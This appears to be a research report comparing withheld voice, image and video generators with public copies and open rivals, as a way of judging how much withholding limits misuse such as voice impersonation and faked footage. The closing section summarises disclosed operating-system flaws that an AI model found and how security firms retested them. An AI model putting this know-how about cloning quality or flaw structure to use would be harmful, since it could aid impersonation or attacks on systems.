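The source of the three-second sample also affects the error rate. The sample can come from a different sentence by the same speaker or from the start of a sentence that the model then continues. VALL-E's published word error rate is 5.9% with a different sentence and 3.8% when it continues one. A copy that scores 5% could therefore look better or worse than the original, depending on which figure it is compared with.

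### Voicebox, scored twice

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared Voicebox with their own voice-cloning model in *Natural Speech 3*. They got samples of Voicebox's output from its developers and also built a copy, so they could score both on the same test. The test used one sentence from each of 40 speakers in LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings. Twelve native speakers judged ten clips per system for similarity and 20 for naturalness.

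| Measure | Real speech | Meta's Voicebox | The copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (SIM-o) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Word error, usual recogniser (%) | 1.94 | 2.03 | 2.14 |
| Word error, more advanced recogniser (%) | 0.68 | 1.81 | 1.24 |
| Similarity to listeners (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Naturalness to listeners, relative to NaturalSpeech 3 | +0.08 | −0.23 | −0.32 |

The size of the gap depends on the measure. On similarity, Meta's samples fell 0.04 short of real speech and the copy fell 0.20 short. On word error there was hardly any gap. The test used forty sentences of about 20 words each, or some 800 words, so the difference between Meta's 2.03% and the copy's 2.14% is roughly one word. With the more advanced recogniser, the copy had about five fewer word errors than Meta's samples. A tester who measured only word error would have judged the copy equal to the original or slightly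 better.

The listeners heard a small difference in similarity, 0.17 on a five-point scale. Ju and colleagues reported no margin of error, and with ten clips per system it can't be narrow. They also noticed that Voicebox did less well on similarity with listeners than with the network, and suspected that unnatural rhythm and intonation were the reason.

The measure to trust depends on the misuse. Someone producing fake news bulletins in bulk needs speech that gets the words right and sounds natural. An impersonator needs to sound like a particular person, so similarity matters most. Ju and colleagues linked high similarity to the risks of fooling voice identification and impersonating a speaker.

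A voice-identification system can use the same kind of score and accept anyone above a threshold. *TacoLM* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a threshold of 0.86 for one such system, and its copy of VALL-E averaged 0.862. (The paper's scores run higher than those in other studies, with real speech at 0.913.) When the average is that close to the threshold, a small drop in similarity means many more clips are rejected, so a gap of 0.16 would matter a great deal.

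The listeners heard much less difference between Voicebox and the copy than the network measured. The copy is therefore a poor guide to whether Voicebox could open a voice lock, but perhaps a fair guide to whether it could fool a person, such as a relative on the telephone. Establishing that would take separate experiments.

There are two obvious reasons to doubt that the 0.16 gap reflects how hard Voicebox is to copy. A competing team built the copy, and its own model looks better if the copy is weak. The training audio also differed. Meta used 60,000 hours of audiobooks it had collected itself, while Ju and colleagues used Libri-Light, a public collection of the same size.

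In *E2 TTS*, Eskimez, Wang and colleagues (2024), also at Microsoft, trained another copy of Voicebox on Libri-Light. It scored 0.658 on similarity, against Meta's published figure of 0.662. Their test, which used 1,132 clips from 39 speakers, differed from Meta's and was probably harder, since NaturalSpeech 3 scored 0.632 on it, against 0.67 in the paper that introduced that model.

So a good copy was possible with public audio, and the choice of audio can't explain most of the gap. The amount of audio doesn't seem to explain most of it either. When Ju and colleagues trained their own model on 1,000 hours and then on 60,000, its similarity score on a small internal test rose from 0.64 to 0.72, which is half the gap between Voicebox and their copy of it.

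Rivalry doesn't fully explain the difference either, because Eskimez and colleagues were also promoting their own model. They gave their copy of Voicebox the same network settings as that model, which is a fair way to treat a rival. Ju and colleagues described their copy in a single sentence, so readers can't tell what went wrong with it. The most likely explanation is that one team built a better copy than the other.

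Eskimez and colleagues then improved their copy beyond Meta's figure. They trained the network on 200,000 hours of speech without transcripts, then on 50,000 hours with transcripts. Similarity rose to 0.695, level with the score for real speech on their test.

Their listeners rated the Voicebox copy without the extra training at 4.73 for similarity to the sample, but real recordings of the same speaker at only 3.91. A clone can copy the mood and background noise of the three-second sample, while a real person may read the next sentence quite differently. In side-by-side comparisons, the same listeners clearly found the real recordings more natural, by 0.78 on a scale that runs to 3. Listeners may therefore still be able to tell a clone from the person even when they rate the clone as more similar to the sample than real speech.

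A weak copy can also stand in for the original without readers noticing. Ju and colleagues tested emotional speech too, using recordings of actors who sounded angry, sad or afraid. For Voicebox they scored only their own copy, which a small symbol beside the name marks as a reproduction. They reported that NaturalSpeech 3 matched the emotion better than every rival, but for Voicebox this shows only that it beat a copy whose similarity score on ordinary speech was a quarter lower than the original's.

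### Copies of VALL-E, from 221 hours of audio to 60,000

Microsoft trained VALL-E on the 60,000 hours of Libri-Light. Most outsiders have had far less computing power, so their copies range widely in scale.

In *VALL-E Revisited*, Bozik, Verberne and Borekens of Leiden University and the speech company Daisys AI trained a copy on 221 hours of clean speech in two languages. They concluded that the design needs less data than people had thought, but they published no test scores, only samples for readers to compare with Microsoft's. Their account of what went wrong is more useful. In training, they had used a mask, which tells a network which parts of its input to ignore. When they left it out at run time, the speech became unintelligible. The model was also sensitive to the settings that control how freely it picks the next code. With low values, its speech was slow, with frequent pauses.

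Neither fault lies in the trained weights, so even a perfectly good copy would produce gibberish if somebody ran it without the mask.

The copy that other researchers have built on is *VALL-E*, by a programmer who publishes as lifeiteng. The network has the dimensions that Microsoft described, but lifeiteng trained it on one graphics card with 560 hours of audio from LibriTTS, another audiobook collection. The project page has audio clips but no scores. The programmer published the code but withheld the weights of well-trained models "to avoid abuse", much as OpenAI had once withheld GPT-2's.

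Ye, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Codec Does Matter*, used that code to train a model on LibriTTS and measured a word error rate of 6.37% and a similarity of 0.33. In one test sentence, the copy pronounced "came so near to London" as something like "camsel knew to lunglan". They then changed only the codec. The usual codecs preserve sound but do little to keep similar speech sounds apart, so the new one also stores features from a network trained on untranscribed speech. With it, the word error rate fell to 4.07%, and in another version to 3.26%. Similarity rose to just over 0.4.

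VALL-E had a word error rate of 3.8% when it continued sentences, as these copies did. A team with about a hundredth of Microsoft's training audio came close to that rate, and perhaps beat it, by replacing one component. Testing only the faithful copy would not have revealed this. A reimplementation shows roughly how well the published method works when others use it, but people who want to misuse a model have no reason to follow that method exactly.

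Song and colleagues trained their own copy of VALL-E on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. The copy had a word error rate of 6.25%, and listeners rated its similarity 3.50 out of 5, a full point below real speech. They claimed in their summary that their own model, TacoLM, beats VALL-E, but they tested it against their copy and not Microsoft's model. TacoLM's word error rate was 5.96%. Microsoft's published rate for the original VALL-E is lower than both, though it was measured with a different recogniser and different test clips.

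Ju and colleagues used the most training data, all 60,000 hours, for their copies of VALL-E and Voicebox. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), who built *Amphion*, a free toolkit for generating speech and music, trained theirs on 45,000 hours and released the weights. The scores below come from slightly different tests.

| Model | Hours of audio | Source of the sample | Word error (%) | Similarity (SIM-o) |
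|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's VALL-E | 60,000 | Same sentence | 3.8 | 0.45 |
| Copy by Ye and colleagues, usual codec | 560 | Same sentence | 6.4 | 0.33 |
| Copy by Song and colleagues | 960 | Same sentence | 6.2 | not comparable |
| Amphion's copy | 45,000 | Same sentence | 3.4 | 0.51 |
| Microsoft's VALL-E | 60,000 | Different sentence | 5.9 | not published |
| Copy by Ju and colleagues | 60,000 | Different sentence | 6.1 | 0.47 |

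Three copies have word error rates between 6.1% and 6.4% despite a hundredfold difference in training audio, but they took different tests, so the similar rates don't mean the extra audio achieved nothing. Ju and colleagues took the sample from a different sentence. The original's error rate on that test was 5.9%, so their copy nearly matched it. The two small copies continued a sentence, and they made over one and a half times as many errors as the original, which had a rate of 3.8% on that test.

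Amphion's copy appears to match or beat Microsoft's original. Wang and colleagues described their scores as comparable to Microsoft's, reporting 0.51 and 3.4% for the copy and 0.51 and 3.8% for the original. Two details make the comparison less certain.

Amphion's copy was tested on clips of 10 to 20 seconds, to match its training audio, while Microsoft tested the original on clips of 4 to 10 seconds. After the three-second opening, the copy had 7 to 17 seconds to fill and the original had only 1 to 7. The longer clips probably help the copy on similarity, because the network that compares voices has more speech to analyze. The effect on word error could go either way, since the model also has more time to drift from the text. The Amphion paper gives no score for real speech on the longer clips, which would have let readers judge how much easier or harder they were.

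The other problem is the 0.51 that the Amphion paper lists as SIM-O for Microsoft's model, VALL-E. Le and colleagues, who had asked VALL-E's developers for the missing figure, list 0.452 for SIM-o and 0.508 for SIM-r, so Amphion's 0.51 for the original is almost certainly a mislabeled SIM-r score. If the copy's own 0.51 really is SIM-o, the copy did better than its developers claimed, scoring 0.51 against the original's 0.45. If it is also SIM-r, the two models tied.

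Given these numbers, the mislabelling can't have made the copy look better, but the longer clips may have. It's reasonable to believe Amphion came close to VALL-E. To show that it matched VALL-E, somebody would have to run the released weights on Microsoft's 4-to-10-second clips and compute both kinds of similarity.

### Whisper as a control

Outsiders can't run VALL-E or Voicebox on a new test, but they can run Whisper, which turns speech into text rather than text into speech. OpenAI released Whisper's weights in 2022 but withheld the training data and training code. People rebuilding Whisper therefore lack much of what people rebuilding VALL-E lack, but they can make a proper comparison by testing the original and the copy on the same recordings.

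Peng, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducing Whisper-Style Training Using an Open-Source Toolkit and Publicly Available Data*, built a copy called OWSM. They had 180,000 hours of audio, about a quarter of OpenAI's 680,000. These are the word error rates of their largest model and of the Whisper model with the same layout:

| Test | Whisper medium (%) | OWSM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clear recordings | 2.8 | 2.7 |
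| TED talks, short clips | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| TED talks, whole | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| FLEURS (sentences read aloud) | 6.4 | 10.9 |
| Wall Street Journal, read aloud | 2.9 | 13.4 |

The copy, OWSM, did slightly better than the original on short clips from TED talks, but it made more than twice as many errors on whole talks, which both models transcribed in 30-second pieces. On the Wall Street Journal test, it made more than four times as many errors as the original. Peng and colleagues attribute most of this gap to capital letters. Their training texts for that newspaper were in capitals, so OWSM tended to transcribe in capitals, which the scoring counted as errors. An earlier version of the copy had scored 3.7%.

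OWSM's good results should also count for less, because it had trained on recordings very similar to those in the tests. Its training data included the training portions of LibriSpeech, the TED collection and several other tests. OpenAI designed Whisper to work on recordings from collections it had not trained on.

The effect of differences in training data is clearest when results are compared by language. OWSM was trained on about 300 hours of Polish speech and had a word error rate of 37%, while Whisper was trained on 4,300 hours and had a rate of 6.8%. For Chinese, OWSM had 16,000 hours to Whisper's 23,000 and made fewer than half as many errors.

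In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) came much closer to Whisper overall. They gathered three million hours of transcribed English audio from the internet, kept the best million, and trained models with Whisper's architecture. On 14 collections of short recordings, their best large model averaged 12.6% word errors and the first large Whisper 12.2%. On seven collections of long recordings, the averages were 11.5% and 10.4%. An earlier version of their large model, which was trained on 440,000 hours in each pass through the data instead of 680,000, had scored 13.0% on the short recordings. More audio thus halved the gap on short recordings but didn't help on long ones.

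Cleaning the data reduced the error rate by far more than the gap that remained. Many transcripts on the internet were produced by other speech recognisers, and some repeat the same line many times. In a trial with their smallest model, Ngo and colleagues got an average word error rate of 37.2% when they removed only the material that wasn't English. Also removing every transcript with repeated lines lowered the rate to 22.7%, with 40% less data. The smallest Whisper scores 20.1%. A team that hadn't removed the repeated lines would have found a gap of 17 points and might have attributed it to something OpenAI kept secret instead of to bad transcripts.

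Whisper is a reason to expect that a careful team can get close to a withheld voice model without its data, and to suspect the copy first when the gap is large. The comparison has limits. Recognising speech is a different problem from producing it, and Ngo and colleagues could compare their models with Whisper's at five sizes during their work, whereas copyists of Voicebox had no original to check against.

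The Whisper copies also expose a weakness in the voice-cloning scores. On the clear recordings in LibriSpeech, a collection of books read aloud in quiet rooms, OLMoASR's best large model and the first large Whisper both have an error rate of 2.7%. On CHiME-6, a collection of noisy conversations at home, the copy's error rate is 29.4% and Whisper's is 25.6%. Almost all the published comparisons between a withheld voice model and its copies use LibriSpeech. If copies of voice models also fall behind on noisy conversations, those tests make them look closer to the original than they would be on a recording of a phone call.

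### Voice models that anyone can download

By 2024 outsiders no longer needed to copy VALL-E or Voicebox to get a model of that quality. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *MaskGCT*, released the code and weights of a voice-cloning model of their own design, which they had trained on 100,000 hours of English and Chinese speech with eight graphics processors. They compared it with Voicebox on LibriSpeech:

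| Measure | Real speech | Voicebox | MaskGCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (SIM-o) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Word error (%) | 1.94 | 2.03 | 2.63 |
| Similarity to listeners (1 to 5) | 4.05 | 3.80 | 4.27 |
| Naturalness to listeners, relative to real speech | 0 | −0.41 | +0.10 |

Voicebox's scores of 0.64 and 2.03% match those Ju and colleagues obtained from Meta's samples, so the comparison is very likely with the original rather than a weak copy. The open model was ahead on similarity and naturalness by more than the margins of error the team reported for its listeners' ratings, but it made somewhat more word errors.

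That last disadvantage is easy to remove. When the team generated five versions of each sentence and kept the best, word errors fell to 1.98% and similarity rose to 0.72. An impersonator who needs one convincing message can do the same by ear. Scoring a single attempt per sentence measures the model's average performance, which understates the results available to someone with time to choose.

MaskGCT performs worse on speech other than audiobooks. On emotional speech, its similarity score was 0.60, compared with 0.67 for real recordings of the same people, and listeners found its speech less natural than the recordings.

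The supply of public training audio has grown too. *Overview of the Amphion Toolkit (v0.2)* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, January 2025) describes a new version of the toolkit that includes Emilia, the 100,000-hour collection used to train MaskGCT. Emilia is larger than the collection Meta used for Voicebox. The toolkit also includes MaskGCT itself, several other voice models, and instructions for running them. The data shortage that limited the small VALL-E copies is no longer much of an obstacle for a team that can pay for the computing.

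By the end of 2024, open voice models had overtaken the models Microsoft and Meta withheld in 2023, at least in how closely they could imitate a stranger's voice reading English. Developers can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so anyone cloning a voice in 2026 can use models at least as good as those. The comparison doesn't cover VALL-E 2, which Microsoft announced and withheld in 2024, because Wang, Zhan and colleagues did not test it.

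## Measuring the gap in image and video generation

Researchers compare a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, or ask people which of two pictures they prefer. They can't count mistakes as they would when a voice clone reads out a known text, because a generated picture has no such text to check it against.

### What the usual scores measure

The most popular score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A network named Inception, which learned to sort photographs into categories, turns each picture into a list of numbers. The tester runs thousands of real and thousands of generated pictures through it and compares the two sets:

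FID = |m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

m₁ and m₂ are the average lists for the two sets. C₁ and C₂ are covariance tables, which record how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Tr adds up the diagonal of a table. With only one number per picture, the FID would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the spreads. If the real pictures averaged 5 with a spread of 2, and the generated ones averaged 6 with a spread of 1, the FID would be 1 + 1 = 2, where lower is better.

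FID is a poor measure of how well a model's images can deceive people. It describes a whole set of images, while someone faking a news photograph needs only one good picture. Inception, the network FID uses to compare images, was trained on ImageNet, where faces are rare, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites several studies that found FID misleading on faces. The usual software also shrinks every picture to 299 pixels a side, which erases small lettering. For video, FID calculated frame by frame stays the same when the frames are shuffled, though any viewer would notice the change.

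Experiments with people support this. *HYPE* (2019) compared FID with people's judgments of how real generated faces looked and found a correlation of −0.029, where −1 would be perfect agreement. It tested too few models to give a precise result. The much larger *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) collected 207,000 answers from over 1,000 people about the output of 41 models. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, made the most realistic pictures, but FID ranked them too low. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), FID ranked CogView2 first, while human judges ranked it third and preferred Stable Diffusion.

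FID can exaggerate a gap too. *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025) compared a model that takes 79 steps to make a face with an imitation that takes one. The imitation had the worse FID, but 30 people who compared pages of 36 faces could hardly see a difference. (Small faces on a crowded page hide flaws, so a single large portrait might have given the imitation away.)

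Voting sites ask people directly. A visitor sees two pictures made from the same request, without knowing which model made which, and picks one. The site turns the votes into ratings R, on the scale chess players use, so that

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that people prefer the leader 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. Voters can see mangled faces and garbled signs, which is a big advantage over FID. But they know that both pictures are artificial and pick the one they like better, so a dull but convincing snapshot can lose to a handsome picture that is obviously fake. The votes also don't measure whether a fake would get past detection software.

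### Four originals and their substitutes

The table pairs four well-known originals with the public models that people compared with them. The delay is the time from the developer's paper or first demonstration of the original to the first release of the substitute. For Sora, the delay ends with the release of Open-Sora 2.0 instead.

| Original and substitute | Parameters | Training material | Delay | Scores |
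|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E; DALL-E mini | 12 billion; 0.4 billion | 250 million captioned images; 15 million | 5 months | No shared test |
| Imagen; DeepFloyd IF | 2 billion; 4.3 billion (main network only) | 860 million captioned images; 1.2 billion | 11 months | FID 7.27; 6.66, each from its own developer |
| DALL-E 2; Stable Diffusion | About 5.5 billion; about 1 billion | 650 million captioned images; about 2 billion | 4 months | Blind votes 542; 455 (version 1.5) or 548 (version 2.1) |
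| Sora; Open-Sora 2.0 | Undisclosed; 11 billion | Undisclosed; 70 million clips | 13 months | About 84.3; 83.6 on VBench |

OpenAI described DALL-E, which generates images from text, in *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), but did not release the full model. That July, volunteers built DALL-E mini, which *DALL·E Mini Model Card* (Dayma, Patil and colleagues, 2021) called an attempt to reproduce DALL-E's results. DALL-E mini went viral in June 2022, after upgrades.

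The only comparison of DALL-E Mini with DALL-E is by eye. The volunteers' own report, Weights & Biases' *DALL-E Mini Explained*, shows samples side by side and describes DALL-E's as "still of a much higher quality". It doesn't separate the effects of size and data, and nobody could have done so from these two models because almost everything about them differed. The copy had a small fraction of the parameters and training images, and represented each picture with 256 tokens instead of 1,024. Training took three days and cost less than $200 in computing, plus about $1,000 for experiments. It stopped while the model was still improving because the project had run out of time.

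DALL-E mini was worst at faces, which the volunteers could partly explain by its image encoder, the part that turns pictures into tokens and back. To save effort, they had used a ready-made encoder trained on ImageNet, and so on few pictures of people. Another 20 hours of training didn't help much. The encoder limited the faces DALL-E mini could draw, however well the rest of the model learned. DALL-E mini was therefore a poor guide to DALL-E's potential for faking photographs of people, because its faces mostly reflected the borrowed encoder.

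The wording of the prompt also affected the results. DALL-E mini drew a good "logo of an armchair in the shape of an avocado" but nothing relevant for "a logo of a computer" until the volunteers asked for "an illustration of a computer". The volunteers displayed the best eight of 128 samples, which they selected with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture fits a caption. OpenAI had selected its own samples from 512.

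Google announced Imagen in May 2022 but withheld the code and a public demonstration, citing the risk of misuse. In April 2023, DeepFloyd, a laboratory within Stability AI, released IF, a model that closely follows Imagen's design. A language model that stays unchanged during training encodes the prompt, one network generates an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and two more enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side.

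DeepFloyd reported a better FID for IF, its copy of Imagen, than Google had reported for the original, 6.66 against 7.27 on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. On that basis, The Decoder's *DeepFloyd IF is a crazy good text-to-image model* reported that IF outperformed Imagen. But each developer measured its own model, and FID shifts with details such as how the tester resizes the pictures and how strictly the model follows the prompt. Outsiders couldn't rerun Imagen to check. Even a properly measured lead of 0.6 would mean little for realism, because FID tracks human judgement so badly. The result is decent evidence that outsiders could build a working model of Imagen's type within a year, using more data and a main network twice as large, but not that IF's pictures were as convincing as Imagen's.

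DALL-E 2 can be compared with publicly released models on a shared test. OpenAI announced it in April 2022 and at first admitted only people on a waiting list. In August, Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion, a smaller model of a different design. On the *Text to Image Leaderboard*, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, DALL-E 2 had 542 points in September 2026. Stable Diffusion 1.5, from October 2022, had 455, and version 2.1, from December 2022, had 548. Voters would pick DALL-E 2 over version 1.5 about 62% of the time. The difference between DALL-E 2 and version 2.1 is too small to show which one voters prefer, since each score has a margin of error of 11 points. So eight months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, people could download a model whose pictures voters liked about as much.

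Part of the gap to version 1.5 may come from the image size used in the test. That model was trained on pictures 512 pixels wide and tends to duplicate heads and limbs in larger pictures. Artificial Analysis quotes its prices for pictures 1,024 pixels wide. If voters also saw pictures of that size, their votes partly reflected a poor choice of image size.

### Sora and Open-Sora, 0.69 points apart

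In February 2024, OpenAI demonstrated Sora, which makes videos from text, with clips of up to a minute. It opened a faster version to customers in December. Meanwhile, HPC-AI Tech had begun a series of open models called Open-Sora. Its report *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) states that the gap between Open-Sora and Sora had shrunk from 4.52% to 0.69%.

Those figures come from VBench, a set of automatic tests for short videos. The total combines a quality score, for how the video looks and moves, with a semantic score, for how well it fits the request. The weights follow from the results for version 1.2 in *Open-Sora* (2024), which had 81.35 for quality, 73.39 for semantics and 79.76 overall:

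0.8 × 81.35 + 0.2 × 73.39 = 79.76

Adding the old gap of 4.52 points puts Sora at about 84.3, so version 2.0 must have scored about 83.6.

With these weights, if two models tied on quality but differed by 3.4 points on following the request, their totals would differ by only 0.69. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1 of Open-Sora, the semantic score rose by 3 points and the quality score fell by 1, so the total fell slightly, even though the newer model was better at showing what the user had asked for.

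Clip length is a bigger difference, and viewers would notice it at once. Open-Sora 2.0 makes clips of about five seconds, while Sora's demonstrations ran for up to a minute. VBench scores short clips, so it can't measure whether a face still looks like the same person throughout a whole minute, which matters a great deal in a fake interview or eyewitness video. It does check whether a subject keeps its appearance from frame to frame within a clip, but a nearly motionless clip passes easily.

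Other flaws are subtler. *VBench-2.0* (2025) states that earlier metrics gave "limited insight" into modern video models, and adds tests of what it calls intrinsic faithfulness, including plausible physics and correct anatomy. *Open-Sora 2.0* itself lists distorted objects and unnatural physics among the problems that remain.

Open-Sora 2.0's score also depends partly on FLUX, a public image model. By default, FLUX generates an image from the request, and Open-Sora 2.0 animates it. Open-Sora 2.0 also started its training from FLUX's weights. This hardly affects marginal risk, because a forger can download FLUX too. But it matters for the claim that a Sora rival costs $200,000, because that figure excludes the cost of training FLUX. It covers only a single successful training run at $2 per GPU-hour.

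HPC-AI Tech ran a blind test in which ten professional evaluators compared clips made from 100 requests, with one attempt per model. They judged visual quality, motion and fit to the request. Open-Sora 2.0 beat rivals such as Runway Gen-3 Alpha and HunyuanVideo on at least two of the three criteria. The named rivals did not include Sora, so the claim that Open-Sora 2.0 nearly equals Sora rests only on VBench.

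Even the Sora in that comparison was probably not the version OpenAI first showed. Outsiders could hardly run hundreds of test requests on Sora before December 2024, when they got access to the faster version.

A gap of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale was easy enough to see. In October 2024, when version 1.2 was the latest Open-Sora, *The Dawn of Video Generation* (2024) compared clips from many models side by side and found a "significant performance gap" between open and closed ones. By comparison, the three early versions of Open-Sora all scored within about 4 points of each other.

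Other open models did overtake the released Sora in blind votes. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena* (2026), which copies ratings from the voting site Arena, listed the original Sora at 1071 in February 2026, two years after OpenAI's demonstration. Alibaba's Wan 2.2 was at 1130 and Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 was at 1171. A 100-point lead means voters would prefer HunyuanVideo 1.5 to Sora about 64% of the time.

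### CLIP as a control

Outsiders can test CLIP, the model that chose DALL-E mini's samples, directly against its copies, which they couldn't do with Imagen. OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its training data, 400 million captioned images. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained copies called OpenCLIP on LAION, a public collection, and tested the originals and copies on the same tasks.

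CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and its caption get similar lists. To measure zero-shot classification accuracy, the tester writes a short description of each category and checks whether the one closest to the picture is correct. "Zero-shot" means that the model gets no labelled examples from the test. For retrieval, the tester starts from a caption and checks whether the right picture is among the five closest.

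| Model | Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average of 35 test sets (%) | Retrieval on COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, L/14 | 400 million | 75.5 | 55.8 | 61.1 |
| OpenCLIP, L/14 | 2 billion | 75.2 | 54.6 | 71.1 |
| OpenCLIP, H/14 (larger) | 2 billion | 78.0 | 56.4 | 73.4 |

The first two models have the same architecture and nearly the same training recipe. Changing the data barely changed ImageNet accuracy but raised retrieval by 10 points. The third model uses the same data as the second with a larger network, which added 2.8 points on ImageNet and 2.3 on retrieval. The change in data therefore affected retrieval far more than the increase in size did, but affected ImageNet accuracy far less.

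"Data" here covers both content and size, because LAION differs from OpenAI's collection in content and is also five times larger. Cherti and colleagues tried to separate the two by training smaller copies on 400 million and on 2 billion pairs. The extra pairs made no difference or made results worse when the model processed 3 or 13 billion examples, counting repeats. They clearly helped at 34 billion, so more data is of little use to a copyist who can't train for longer.

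The team also measured how fast errors fall as computing grows. They fitted the curve

E = β × C^α

where E is the error rate, C the total computing and α a negative number. For ImageNet, α was −0.16 for OpenAI's models and −0.11 for the copies. Ten times the computing therefore removes about 31% of the originals' errors but only 22% of the copies'. On COCO retrieval the order reverses, with 11% for the originals and 17% for the copies. OpenAI's curve rests on only three models, so the exact figures are shaky.

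If the pattern holds, copying the smallest size first is a less reliable check than it seemed for GPT-2, because a copy can match the original at a small size and fall behind at a large one if its training data suits the test less well. Cherti and colleagues suspected the data because they had largely ruled out the main difference in training method, the number of examples per step, which changed results by half a point at most.

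CLIP recognises pictures rather than making them, so none of these scores directly measures deception. But image generators depend on it. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP to process prompts, and version 2.1, which matched DALL-E 2, uses OpenCLIP. Testers also use CLIP to score how well a generated picture fits its caption, but these scores can be wrong. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, two generators scored higher than real photographs with their real captions, although people thought the photographs fitted best.

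### Open image and video models in 2026

Open models remain well behind closed ones on still images. On Artificial Analysis' September list, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst led with 1195 points, and the best open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, had 1035. That gap means voters would prefer the closed model about 72% of the time. The earliest closed model on the list to outscore Qwen-Image-2.1 was Google's Nano Banana Pro, from November 2025, so the lag is about ten months, longer than most estimates for language models.

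Arena (2026) had the same two models in front in its art category on 29 November and described Qwen-Image-2.1 as having "86% of the frontier score". This figure makes the gap sound smaller than it is. These ratings have no natural zero, so adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would turn 86% into 92% without changing any votes. In a direct comparison, people would choose the closed model about three times out of four. Arena's overall image ranking from mid-November gives nearly the same result, with 1429 for the best closed model and 1227 for the best open one.

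A model that trails the leader can still be harmful. Qwen-Image-2.1 is almost 500 points ahead of DALL-E 2 on Artificial Analysis' list, so voters would prefer its images about 94% of the time. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen-Image series, and Ideogram, whose Ideogram 4.0 is also open-weight, have worked hard to make lettering legible, and garbled lettering has long been an easy way to spot a fake.

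In video, the gap nearly closed within weeks. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* had two closed models at 1211 and the best open one, LTX-2.3 Fast, at 976, so voters would prefer either closed model to LTX about 79% of the time. In July, the Chinese company MiniMax released H3, a model with 33 billion parameters. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3* reported that it ranked first for video editing and second for text-to-video on Artificial Analysis. It also reported that H3 was the first open model to top any of the firm's video rankings.

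H3 makes clips of four to 15 seconds with stereo sound. Users can guide it with up to nine pictures, three video clips and three recordings, and can train it further on footage of a particular person. In August it scored 1184 on Artificial Analysis' *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, from March, scored 1191, and Google's Gemini Omni Flash, from May, scored 1182. The differences are within the margin of error, which puts the lag at two to four months.

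MiniMax withheld the part of H3 that raises the resolution to 2K and the part that prepares requests and reference material, so the version people can download runs at no more than 768p. Voters in August may well have rated the sharper service instead, since Artificial Analysis listed that entry at $7.80 per minute of video, while an entry labelled 768p cost $4.80 in November on its *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*.

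Closed models have also improved. ByteDance released Seedance 2.5, which makes 30-second clips, on the day the H3 weights came out. In a later Arena ranking of text-to-video models, a Google model was first with 1515 points and MiniMax's open model was eighth with 1462, so voters would prefer Google's about 58% of the time.

The strong position of open video models depends heavily on H3. On the November list of open-weight models, H3 had 1159 points, and Pika H3 Flex, which, judging by its name, builds on H3, had 1124. The next best text-to-video model on the list, LTX-2.5 Fast, had 939, so it loses to H3 almost four times out of five.

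## Checking that the substitute faced the same task: Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, most outsiders could not run it, but they could read about some of the software flaws it had found. Within days, security firms were testing public models on the same flaws, and some of those models found them too. These results are stronger evidence about Mythos if the public models had to do more of the work that Mythos did.

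### What Mythos had to do

Most of the tests used two of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues had described.

FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, had a 17-year-old flaw that let an attacker on the internet take full control of a machine running its file-sharing service. One function copied part of an incoming message into a 128-byte space, 32 bytes of which were already in use. It did not check that the data fit into the remaining 96 bytes, and the rest of the system let through up to 400 bytes. Carlini and colleagues called this flaw fairly straightforward.

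The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which let an attacker crash a machine remotely, is much harder to see because it combines three mistakes. The program tracks which data the other machine has received but does not check where a reported range begins. Its comparison of two positions gives wrong answers when they are extremely far apart. As a result, it can write to a list entry that it has just deleted. Someone who notices only one of these mistakes could reasonably conclude that it is harmless.

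Some tests also used a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a software library that handles video. The flaw is that a counter can reach a number the library also uses to mean "empty". Anthropic thought the flaw would be hard to turn into an attack.

The work has four stages. The first is searching, which means deciding which parts of a large program to examine. The second is spotting what is wrong with a given piece of code. The third is rejecting false alarms, and the fourth is building an attack that works. Mythos did all four on FreeBSD, scanning hundreds of files over several hours and producing a complete attack.

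In emails reported in flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told a critic that he had written a scaffold for finding flaws in Linux, switched it to FreeBSD and started it, then used a separate scaffold for the attack. So a person chose the operating system and organised the work in advance, but nobody told Mythos which file contained the flaw.

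### Spotting a flaw in a few lines of code

The best-known test came from AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and repair software flaws. Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE took the faulty functions from FreeBSD and OpenBSD, added some context, and gave them to eight cheap or open-weight models. Each model got one request and no tools.

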